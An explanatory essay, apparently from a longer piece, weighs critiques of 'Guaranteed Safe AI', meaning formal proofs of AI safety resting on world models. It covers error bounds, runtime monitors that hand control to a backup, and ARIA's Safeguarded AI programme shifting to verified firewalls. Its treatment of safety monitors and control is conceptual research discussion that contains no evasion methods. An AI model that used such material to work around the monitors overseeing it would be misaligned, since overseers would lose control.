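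Critics doubt that proofs can rely on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for property-based testing, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

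Fetzer's objection matters more for a self-driving car than for a compression library. A proof about the library relies on assumptions about a processor that engineers designed to be predictable, while a proof about the car also relies on assumptions about how pedestrians behave. No proof can establish such assumptions, and observations can only corroborate them.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that acts ten times a second, with ε = 10^-6, the guaranteed probability of safety is 96% over an hour but only 42% over a day. This is a worst case, because it counts every error in the model as a disaster.

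If the only evidence for ε is a record of steps on which the model was right, the rule of three applies. A 99% guarantee for one day requires an ε of about 10^-8, and supporting that with 95% confidence takes about 300 days of error-free observation in the same conditions. Proving the controller correct doesn't reduce the observation time.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives another, more promising reply, which is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, if an infusion pump must never deliver more than 10 millilitres an hour, its model can assume that the real flow is always within 5% of the setting, without predicting it precisely. If the software never sets more than 9.5, the flow can't exceed 9.975, and the proof covers every possibility within the range. Engineers can often justify such a range from physics and the pump's design, as well as from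 past observations.

A safer model makes the system less useful. If the engineers trust the flow only to within 50%, the software must not set more than 6.6, and some patients won't get enough of the drug. In models of people or economies, a range wide enough to trust may rule out almost every action.

The reply also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simple backup system when they disagree. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps. Such a monitor works well if it notices the problem in time and there is a safe state to return to. A pump has one, because it can stop and sound an alarm, but there is none once a machine has made and shipped a dangerous virus.

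Whether such machines can be proven safe depends heavily on the specification. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader objected that proving a narrower property would be enough, such as that the machine never makes certain known pathogens. Developers could prove something close to that with hardly any biology, but it wouldn't protect against new pathogens.

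Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker's model can be good enough for one plan to work without covering everything the system might do, as a verifier's model must. They argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others examine those assumptions.

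When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already directing a British programme to develop this approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he later stopped a planned competition for teams to build specialised AI, because he expected ordinary models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that £18 million will go into modelling and verification tools instead. She also thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time to allow powerful AI only behind verified safeguards.

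The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The reasons given for the change are faster AI progress and politics, so the change isn't an admission that the critics were right. Still, a firewall needs a much simpler world model than a power grid does. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme aims to help people examine both.
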